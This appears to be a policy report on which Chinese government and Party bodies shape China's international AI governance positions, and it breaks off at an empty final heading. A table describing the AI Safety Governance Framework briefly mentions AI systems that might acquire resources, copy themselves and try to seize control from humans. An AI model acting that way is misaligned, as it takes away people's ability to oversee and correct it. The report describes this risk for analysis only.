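# The government agencies behind China's international AI governance positions

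## Who makes AI policy in China, and who speaks for it abroad?

China's positions on how the world should govern artificial intelligence come from several bodies with different jobs. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) represents the country in most negotiations. The internet regulator, the science, industry and commerce ministries, the economic planning commission and the government of Shanghai also take part. All of these bodies answer to the Communist Party leadership.

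In 2026 the people who spoke for China on AI included diplomats, a science official and a trade negotiator. In May, Ambassador Fu Cong co-chaired a United Nations meeting on helping countries build their own AI capacity, and Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave a speech there, according to Fudan University (2026). In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, spoke at an event in Xi'an alongside the UN's deputy secretary-general, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). In September, Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side at trade talks in New York with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the two teams also discussed AI (*China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations*, 2026).

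### Party and state

China is a "party-state" in which the Communist Party makes the decisions and leaves administration to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes interlocking Party and government hierarchies that run down to small towns, with the Party leader outranking the government leader at each level. For example, Shanghai's Party secretary outranks its mayor. At the top, General Secretary Xi Jinping leads the Politburo, about two dozen senior officials, and its seven-member Standing Committee, the highest decision-making body. The State Council is the government's cabinet. Premier Li Qiang, the Party's second-ranking official, heads it with four vice premiers. Below them are 21 ministries and three ministerial-level commissions.

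A Party commission is a body of senior leaders that directs one policy area, such as cyberspace, science or foreign affairs. *Xi's Control Room*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes these commissions as political "supra-ministries" with authority over both Party and state organs.

The commissions set direction, and the State Council issues the major plans, including the national AI plan of 2017 and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. Ministries and agencies of similar standing write nearly all the rules. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this division of labour in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He adds that the leaders above the ministries matter for approval but seldom work on detailed requirements. The Party's own account is similar. The Politburo reviewed regulations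 for its coordinating bodies in June 2025 and told them to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks and to "avoid taking over others' functions", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025). The warning was probably given because some of those bodies had been overstepping.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs. Scholars criticised the draft in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the July version was less strict. The CAC signed it first and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, signed second, ahead of five other ministries and agencies. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy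 at the Crossroads*, treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence, and outsiders have few better ones.

### Rank, and what it means to be a commission's office

Chinese agencies, provinces, universities and state companies all hold bureaucratic ranks, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. Often they cannot even compel each other to coordinate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2013). Its table of ranks puts ministries on the same level as provinces and the four cities, including Shanghai, that are directly under the central government. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Government Structure* also gives provinces the same rank as ministries.

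If Chinese diplomats promise something abroad that the industry ministry dislikes, the Foreign Ministry cannot order that ministry, its equal in rank, to comply. It has to persuade it or appeal to a superior they share. Getting the army's cooperation is harder, according to the 2013 study, because the Party's military commission ranks level with the whole State Council. The Foreign Ministry must report up to the State Council, which may have to go on to the Politburo. Xi has reorganised much of the top of the system since then, but rank still matters. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the agencies on both sides of US-China AI talks, says the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage AI at home.

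Some agencies have a way around the problem because they also serve as the office of a Party commission. Wen-Hsuan Tsai (2026), in *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics*, explains that such an office gathers information and drafts the documents that the commission's leader reads out at meetings. It also checks whether departments have carried out instructions, and if one delays, the office can telephone for an update, send an investigation notice or visit in person. The office is usually inside the department with the largest stake in the subject. Hosting it does not raise a ministry above its peers in rank, but it does let the ministry write what senior leaders read and press other departments on their behalf.

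Two of the bodies that matter for AI also serve as the offices of Party commissions. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows that the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one organisation with two names. Cai Qi, who is Xi's chief of staff and fifth in the Party, chairs that commission. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) became the office of a new Central Science and Technology Commission, which is chaired by Ding Xuexiang, sixth in the Party. The senior official who presented the change to legislators called MOST the commission's "working body", in remarks published by China's State Council. These are the formal arrangements, and it is much harder to see how the offices use their position on AI. Tsai notes that the Party treats even the order of precedence inside such groups as too sensitive to publish.

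### The agencies

The table below relies mainly on Sheehan and Asia Society for the central agencies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists its AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, as head of its arms control department.

| Body | Main task in AI | Mostly faces |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry (MFA) | Represents China in most international AI negotiations. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI work across the ministry. | Outward |
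| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Regulates the internet and data, and leads in writing and enforcing binding AI rules. It hosts the World Internet Conference but has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. | Inward |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, which it co-signs. Institutes under it set standards and test products. | Inward |
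| Science ministry (MOST) | Plans and funds research and advises the leadership on where science is heading. It sent a vice-minister to the first global AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. | Both ways |
| Planning commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and leads the AI+ initiative. It also reportedly coordinates AI policy across ministries, a role the government has never announced. | Inward |
| Commerce ministry (MOFCOM) | Handles trade talks and export controls, and so deals with AI when chips, sanctions or cross-border deals are at issue. | Outward |
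| Shanghai government | Runs a city with the rank of a province and promotes its AI industry. It hosts the yearly World AI Conference (WAIC), where China announces many of its international proposals. | Both ways |

The Chinese officials with authority over AI at home tend not to be the ones who deal with foreigners. Sheehan finds that those best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so. Asia Society similarly says that the foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but cannot get the security, industrial and planning agencies to support the result. China addressed this problem at its May 2024 AI talks with the United States by sending a broad delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry and including MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The police, the intelligence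 service and the army also have large stakes in AI but are less visible in its diplomacy.

The science ministry's standing is the hardest of these bodies' to judge. It lost functions in a 2023 reorganisation of Party and state, and the introduction to the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it "weakened". Sheehan puts more weight on its gains, saying that it gave up side duties such as agricultural science, moved closer to the Party leadership, and is now compared by people in China to the White House science office. Both readings can be right, since a ministry can run fewer programmes and still have more influence with the leadership. The NDRC gained more clearly, because the same reorganisation placed a new National Data Administration under it (NPC Observer, 2023). According to Sheehan, this took some power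 over data away from the CAC.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and other harm from the systems themselves, while security means protection against enemies. In Chinese politics, *anquan* also covers censorship and the Party's hold on power. The CAC, for instance, uses "content security" to mean keeping politically unwelcome material out of AI output.

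In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a Party meeting that sets economic and social direction about once every five years, called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in Singer and Sheehan's translation. Translating "safety" as "security" would be just as faithful to the Chinese. Foreign readers may expect tests for dangerous behaviour in advanced models if they read "safety", but tighter control of data, networks and speech if they read "security". Some observers took the line as a sign that the government would formalise its work on the risks of the most advanced AI, but Singer and Sheehan write that months then passed without clear signs of a safety institution connected to the government.

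The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and translators sometimes give both. Sheehan, for example, translates the name of a new group at TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, as the "AI Safety/Security Working Group". The word can also be used to argue for growth, on the view that slow progress in AI is itself a danger. The AI scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the generative AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a Party phrase in which "security" is *anquan*.

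### Timeline, 2017–2026

Singer and Sheehan cover most of the events up to early 2025, and Asia Society most of those from then until May 2026.

- July 2017: The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.
- July 2023: The CAC and six other bodies issue the rules on generative AI.
- October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that becomes the base text of China's AI diplomacy.
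- November 2023: A vice-minister from MOST attends the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- May 2024: Chinese and US officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden affirm in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launches in Paris.
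- July 2025: At WAIC in Shanghai, China releases a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- May 2026: Xi and President Donald Trump meet in Beijing, and China announces a new government dialogue on AI with the United States.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries found WAICO in Shanghai.
- September 2026: China and the United States hold their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, as a Commerce Ministry spokesperson confirms in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

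### Safety alongside growth and influence

Chinese leaders and agencies call for AI that is safe and stays under human control. Xi has told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of dangers that technical bodies under the CAC revised in September 2025, covers the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. The leadership also wants AI to develop quickly and spread through the whole economy, and it wants a large say in the international bodies that will set the rules. These aims are compatible in principle, since people may adopt a technology faster if they trust it. But they can conflict, as they did in 2023, when regulators softened the draft rules on generative AI at a time of weak growth and a widening gap with American companies. It is unclear why China's position combines these aims. Agencies with different priorities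 may each be adding their own part, the leaders may want all of it, or they may have chosen the language of safety for its effect on foreign audiences.

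## What does the Foreign Ministry want, and what can it commit China to?

The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's AI work and also deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the ministry, the department covers arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and security, and organises treaty negotiations on those subjects. That description does not mention AI, although Sun Xiaobo is both department head and AI coordinator. In the spring of 2026, Sun spoke for China at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July he answered reporters' questions about WAIC in Shanghai, and in October he led China's delegation to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

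### Why arms control diplomats handle AI

Chinese diplomats took up AI early as a weapons problem, which is probably why arms control specialists still handle it. In September 2020 Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. In the speech, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言* (Li, 2020), he grouped AI with cyber, space and biological technology as fields with both civilian and military uses, and accused "some countries" of turning them into weapons. He proposed "preventive" arms control diplomacy, in which states would assess the military uses of a new technology early and then negotiate rules for them. He also attacked "technology decoupling" and asked for non-discriminatory export controls that included all countries, and for developing countries to share equally in scientific progress.

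A single diplomat was therefore already warning about dangerous technology and complaining about restrictions on trade in it. Other ministries may have helped clear the speech, but it suggests that China's position could include both safety and development without each coming from a different agency.

The department soon took up AI issues other than weapons. In December 2021 its deputy head, Ma Shengkun, spoke publicly about ethical norms for AI researchers, according to *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021) in China Daily. In November 2022 the ministry published a position paper on AI ethics. The paper appears in the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list the department keeps alongside its lists on nuclear issues, outer space and information security.

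Sun's second title, Coordinator for AI Affairs, was modelled on one in cyber diplomacy. The department already had a Coordinator for Cyber Affairs, Wang Lei, in October 2019, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of the department's speeches. When Sun co-chaired AI talks with Britain in May 2025, the ministry called him only director-general, in *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By 20 October 2025, it was calling him Coordinator for AI Affairs, in *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). The ministry may have created the title between those dates, or created it earlier and left it out of the notice about Britain. It is unclear whether anyone held it before Sun.

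Asia Society considers the Foreign Ministry's arms control department a natural partner for the US State Department on escalation and nuclear risk, because the State Department also has an arms control bureau with responsibility for emerging technology. But it doubts that an arms control approach would work for talks on testing and releasing commercial models, because companies have so much money at stake. China's diplomats for North America, rather than the arms control department, led the 2024 meeting with Washington in Geneva, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

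### What the department wants from AI diplomacy

Sun set out the ministry's aims in Xi'an in August 2026. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), he called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and asked for rules that all countries accept, with more say for developing countries. He warned against letting a few countries or companies "monopolize AI resources". Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had made a similar case at the UN a year earlier, asking for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

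These demands resemble an older argument in arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Chinese diplomats call this right "peaceful uses" and have defended it for chemistry as well as nuclear energy. In November 2021 the First Committee adopted a resolution promoting cooperation on peaceful uses in international security generally, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists it among the department's documents. The ministry now makes a very similar argument about AI, that all countries should guard against misuse and nobody should use that danger as a reason to withhold the technology.

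China has a stake in the argument because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since October 2022. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) see Chinese diplomacy as partly defensive, driven by fear that Western countries will contain and isolate China. They cite Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, who told the General Assembly that American trade restrictions undermine developing countries' "right to development". Fu headed the Department of Arms Control in 2019–2021, so some of the same people have made the argument about both weapons and AI.

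Chinese diplomats have even sought allies in the UN Human Rights Council, where other countries often criticise China. Qiao-Franco and van Beek count three joint statements that China initiated there in 2023 and 2024, on protecting children, women and people with disabilities from harm by AI. The statements also called for respect for each country's sovereignty, laws and "national conditions".

Consensus helps China because a text that needs every state's agreement cannot contain a rule that China opposes. The UN route also suits the ministry, because diplomats usually represent China in UN bodies, whereas trade officials lead when AI comes up in trade talks. The ministry may therefore be keener on the UN than other agencies are, but this is only an inference from which officials represent China in each forum, and the leadership has its own reasons to prefer the UN.

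The ministry kept this position even after China opened a separate AI dialogue with the United States. In September 2026, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue meant a shift towards the American approach. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the dialogue part of a constructive relationship with the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

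### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade projects abroad. The Initiative's Chinese text is available as the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). It opens by giving equal weight to development and security (*anquan*) and asking countries to exchange information and prevent risks together. Its stated aim is to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

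Several clauses concern sovereignty. China says that anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's political system. In other clauses, China asks states to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and asks all countries, "especially major powers", to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI.

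Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that the Initiative and a similar 2020 initiative on data security impose no specific commitments or strict rules. In their view, the two texts help China claim the moral high ground, challenge American dominance and attract developing countries that have had little influence over international rules.

The Foreign Ministry published the Initiative on 20 October 2023, and the arms control department keeps it among its position papers. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission, the city's planning agency, posted the text on its website the same day. It is unclear who wrote the Initiative, or whether the CAC or any other central agency joined in issuing it.

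The Initiative refers to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, a phrase Chinese diplomats also use elsewhere, which suggests that the ministry contributed to the text. The clause against manipulating opinion is closer to the CAC's work, though a diplomat could easily have written it.

Experts working for the science ministry (MOST) are another possible source. In 2019 the ministry set up a committee of officials and scholars to develop an ethical framework for AI research. Its chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also leads an institute that advises the Foreign Ministry, according to Asia Society, so the committee's ideas could easily have reached the diplomats. But similar language does not prove that the diplomats borrowed from the committee. Xi had told the Politburo in 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and both groups could have taken the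 phrase from him.

### From principles to resolutions and training courses

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and data they need to use AI. It passed by consensus with 143 co-sponsors, nearly three-quarters of the UN's members. The co-sponsor figure comes from *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), a speech the Chinese delegation gave at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in October 2024. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so co-sponsoring one commits a state to little, but the number still shows how widely the ministry could gather support.

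China and Zambia followed up in September 2024 with a high-level meeting at the UN, where China presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. In it, China promised ten actions covering infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety governance. The two countries also co-chair the Group of Friends, an informal coalition of UN members interested in AI capacity building. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that the group's May 2026 meeting in New York drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations. At the meeting, Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, called for AI that serves the priorities of the Global South (developing countries). Having an African co-chair makes it harder to dismiss the group as a purely Chinese project.

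The ministry also organises training workshops for foreign officials at leading universities:

- In May 2025, Ma Zhaoxu opened the second one at Tsinghua, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025).
- In October 2025, officials from over 20 countries attended the third, at East China Normal University in Shanghai.
- In September 2026, representatives of 37 countries came to one at Peking University, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told them that AI could end up "making the rich richer and the strong stronger".

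The department has taken the same approach to the OPCW, a body it knows well. *中国代表团在禁化武组织第108届执理会议题8“新兴技术”下的发言*, a Chinese statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, announced the organisation's first AI training course, to be held with the Chinese government in Shanghai on 17–20 June 2025. It was to cover AI in chemical research and industry, and how AI could help countries carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such a course lets China promote its AI and its ideas about governing AI to arms control officials.

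At WAIC in July 2025, the Foreign Ministry released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Zheng Shanjie, head of the NDRC, the state planning agency, released a collection of Chinese AI projects abroad (Huanqiu, *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图*, 2025). The conference was thus used both to present plans for governing AI and to promote Chinese technology. The Foreign Ministry was listed first among the ten hosts, but it usually comes first in the State Council's order of ministries, so its position is weak evidence of its influence. At the high-level meeting, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu greeted the science minister and Shanghai's mayor, and described Xi's Initiative as a "blueprint" for global AI governance (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

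Two months later the ministry added an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, named after the domestic programme. In July 2026 assistant minister Liu Bin watched several more countries sign WAICO's founding agreement, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). When China published a progress report on its capacity-building plan that October, Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join the organisation, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

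China can do most of this by paying for courses, hosting meetings and sharing technology. The UN resolution and the workshops do not require a Chinese regulator to delay a model or a Chinese company to submit to foreign inspection. When Sun listed China's contributions since the Initiative, he named the resolution, the capacity-building plan, the AI+ cooperation initiative and WAICO, all mainly about cooperation and access. He cited the 2023 rules on generative AI and the AI Safety Governance Framework as evidence that China takes safety seriously. Both came from the CAC's side of the government, so the ministry relies on another agency's work to show that China has acted on safety.

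### Military AI

China supports human control of weapons but has become less willing to sign detailed texts about it. On 15 June 2026 Shen Jian, China's current disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. He asked for a consensus-based framework that includes every country and called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

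The main test outside the UN has been a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first summit's text in 2023 but not the second's, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the third, making it the first REAIM text without either country, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The table uses RSIS's counts for the first two summits and, for the third, the list of 45 states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

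| Summit | Text | States endorsing | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Did not endorse |

China's preference for the UN cannot fully explain this record, because the 2023 summit was also outside the UN. Lee describes the first text as "modest", while officials in Seoul called the second more "action-oriented". China seems to have been comfortable with a general appeal but less so with a detailed document.

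Li Chijiang, deputy head of the arms control department, led the delegation to the third summit. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes the ministry's account of his remarks. Li said that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage and that China would not enter an AI arms race. But he also said that China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces, in line with its needs for security and for building up its military.

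Geopolitechs also summarises an argument by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, that China refused to sign partly because the principles were vague and could lock in Western technological dominance. Jin added that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. Jin's explanations are not official, but the point about room to develop fits Li's own remarks.

GZERO Media (2024) reported that the Seoul text included a pledge to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Chinese diplomats declined to endorse the text in September 2024, but two months later Xi affirmed a similar principle with Biden in Lima. He may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to give the assurance directly to an American president.

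The military's role in these decisions is largely hidden. Asia Society describes a separate military channel under the Party's Central Military Commission, whose science and technology body follows commercial breakthroughs and connects them to military users. It has small groups for this work, which are visibly active in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. The military can therefore send its own assessments of AI to China's top leaders without going through the Foreign Ministry.

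It is unclear whether military officers helped write Li's remarks or opposed the REAIM texts. The sentence about the needs of the armed forces seems like something they would want, but diplomats could have added it themselves. The ministry could hardly have accepted limits on Chinese weapons against the army's wishes unless senior leaders had decided the matter, given the military commission's rank.

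### How far the ministry's word goes

The ministry would need other agencies, which it cannot direct, to carry out its promises on civilian AI. Suppose China and another country wanted to agree on tests for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Diplomats could negotiate the wording, but they would need outside specialists to say whether the tests worked and other agencies to make Chinese companies run them.

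The ministry relies heavily on outside experts, especially those at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan is the institute's founding dean, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary dean. Asia Society judges that such experts give the ministry ideas but not the staff or mandate to assess the risks of particular advanced models. Xue also works for MOST's committee, so the two ministries hear from some of the same people. When they take similar positions on AI, it may be because they bargained or because they had the same advisers.

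The ministry's formal rank probably understates its weight. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, also sits on the Politburo, which places him above an ordinary minister, so his statements are more likely than a department head's to reflect a position agreed at the top. In October 2026 he told American visitors that China and the United States had a responsibility to develop and govern AI well together and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His diplomats also invoke Xi's authority. Sun named Xi ten times in his Xi'an speech and supported each of his four proposals with a remark by Xi.

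Other agencies respond to that authority. The NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC all sent officials to Sun's talks with Britain in May 2025. The technical committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework said it wrote the framework to implement Xi's Initiative. Any of these agencies would find it awkward to contradict a text that carries Xi's name.

Agencies can follow Xi's language without taking direction from diplomats, though. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that officials often cite his ideas to show loyalty to the broad national strategy, while technical and economic concerns drive the rules. They also note that the technical committee, unusually, published its framework in English, and conclude that it was writing for foreigners. The framework is voluntary, so even this example does not show an agency changing a binding rule because of a promise the ministry made abroad.

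## How does the internet regulator's idea of safety enter China's position?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first managed online content, and its binding AI rules still deal mainly with what models tell people. Since 2024, technical bodies under it have also written about models that could help people build weapons or hack computers, and about AI systems that escape human control. Chinese diplomats cite that work abroad as evidence that China takes safety seriously, so the regulator's idea of safety matters to China's international position.

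### An agency close to the propaganda system

Zhuang Rongwen has run the CAC since 2018 and still held the post on 1 December 2026, when the CAC reposted his article *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026) from *Qiushi*, a leading Party journal. *Qiushi* lists him as director of the CAC, director of the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society calls this combination a "triple hat" that ties AI regulation directly to the Party's control of information. Zhuang already held the propaganda post in 2018, according to Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018). The Party's discipline inspectors for the Propaganda Department also attended a CAC staff meeting in November 2026, according to the CAC's notice.

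The CAC is close to China's top leaders. Xi chaired the cyberspace commission before Cai Qi did, Sheehan writes, and Asia Society expects AI warnings that pass through the CAC to reach the leadership quickly. Cai also enforces ideological discipline and sits on the Party's national security commission, so he probably hears about AI as both a political and a security danger.

According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry led on AI from 2017 to early 2020 and the CAC was marginal. During the crackdown on technology companies that followed, the CAC beat rival agencies to become the main technology regulator, adding cybersecurity, data and algorithms to its original work on content.

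### How a generative AI service gets clearance

In 2017 the Party turned on ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms chose the news people saw in its Chinese apps. Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms to that dispute. The rules required companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust trending-topic lists by hand to reflect government priorities.

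The rules also created an algorithm registry, which the CAC later reused for deepfakes and generative AI. It covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must explain how they trained and deployed the algorithm, list the datasets they used, and submit a report assessing the algorithm's security (*anquan*, which also means safety). The public can see a shortened version of the filing once the algorithm is registered.

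This filing system is now the main route to clearance for generative AI, according to Asia Society. Developers of large language models must also complete security assessments, which the CAC works on with technical bodies, including some linked to the industry ministry and the police. The CAC also requires testing before release, following methods set out in technical standards.

Political content came first in the regulator's idea of safety. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that developers must in practice keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's output. Outside testers have found leading Chinese models refusing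 or evading questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi.

The registry reflects the same priority, since it covers models that could sway the public, regardless of how capable they are. A company that used a very powerful model only for its own research might not have to file, even though the model could be dangerous.

According to Zhuang, more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed the filing by December 2026, and together they had over 5 billion registered users. China had 1.125 billion internet users a year earlier, so the total presumably counts many people several times. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies used metaphors to explain them. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

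The CAC's rules have always had social and economic aims as well as political ones. While officials were drafting the 2021 rules, the public was angry about delivery companies whose algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work, and the government was confronting big technology firms over their market power. The final text included protections for workers and limits on price discrimination. Sheehan ranks controlling information as the first goal of China's AI rules and addressing the technology's social, ethical and economic effects as the second.

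### Two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The CAC's agenda widened again around 2024. In August, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The first AI Safety Governance Framework came out two weeks later, and a second version followed in September 2025.

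Two bodies under the CAC released the second version. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and writes many of China's technical standards for AI. CNCERT is the national emergency-response centre for computer security. It has branches in the provinces and also runs the CAC's website. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafting group was much wider and included research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

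The table compares what the two versions say about three dangers. The entries for the first version come from the official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), and those for the second come mainly from Sheehan and Singer's account.

| Danger | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. | Terrorists and extremists could get such knowledge from models that look up outside documents as they answer. |
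| Cyberattack | AI could find software flaws, crack passwords, and write malicious code and phishing emails. | Cyber misuse stays on the list. Open-source models could also make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". |
| Loss of human control | AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. | Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. |

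The 2024 text already covered all three dangers, and the second version mainly changed the emphasis and detail. Loss of control was the last of the "ethical risks" in 2024, after discrimination and disruption to the social order, but human control came first in a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI in 2025. Both versions include one of the main defences against weapons misuse, advising developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training.

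The second version also added a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The first version had introduced only the idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious".

The 2024 text lists political and economic risks alongside extreme ones such as AI seizing power. The political risks include threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape how a population thinks. The text also counts foreign export restrictions, such as American chip controls, as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. A single technical committee compiled the list, so this mixture, like the one in Li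 Song's 2020 speech, did not need bargaining between ministries.

"Loss of control" is a loose term too. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI. The paper distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. The Framework uses the term even more broadly. In the first version, it also covers failures in systems such as self-driving cars after misuse or an outside attack, and in the second it covers weapons knowledge getting into the wrong hands.

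Zhuang, the head of the CAC, wrote in *Qiushi* that the regulator's work now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He named technology getting out of control as a growing risk, but his examples were deepfakes, false information, poisoned training data, criminals exploiting agents, and addictive or biased algorithms. *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (Zhuang, 2026), published a month earlier, did mention agents that break into computer systems autonomously.

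Most of the *Qiushi* article is about cleaning up the internet. Zhuang reported that regulators had removed 828 million items of illegal or harmful information and acted against 170 million accounts during the 2021–2025 plan. He also repeated Xi's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long if it fails to master the internet. The CAC does consider extreme AI risks, but its director gives them far less space than online opinion.

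### Turning the list into tests

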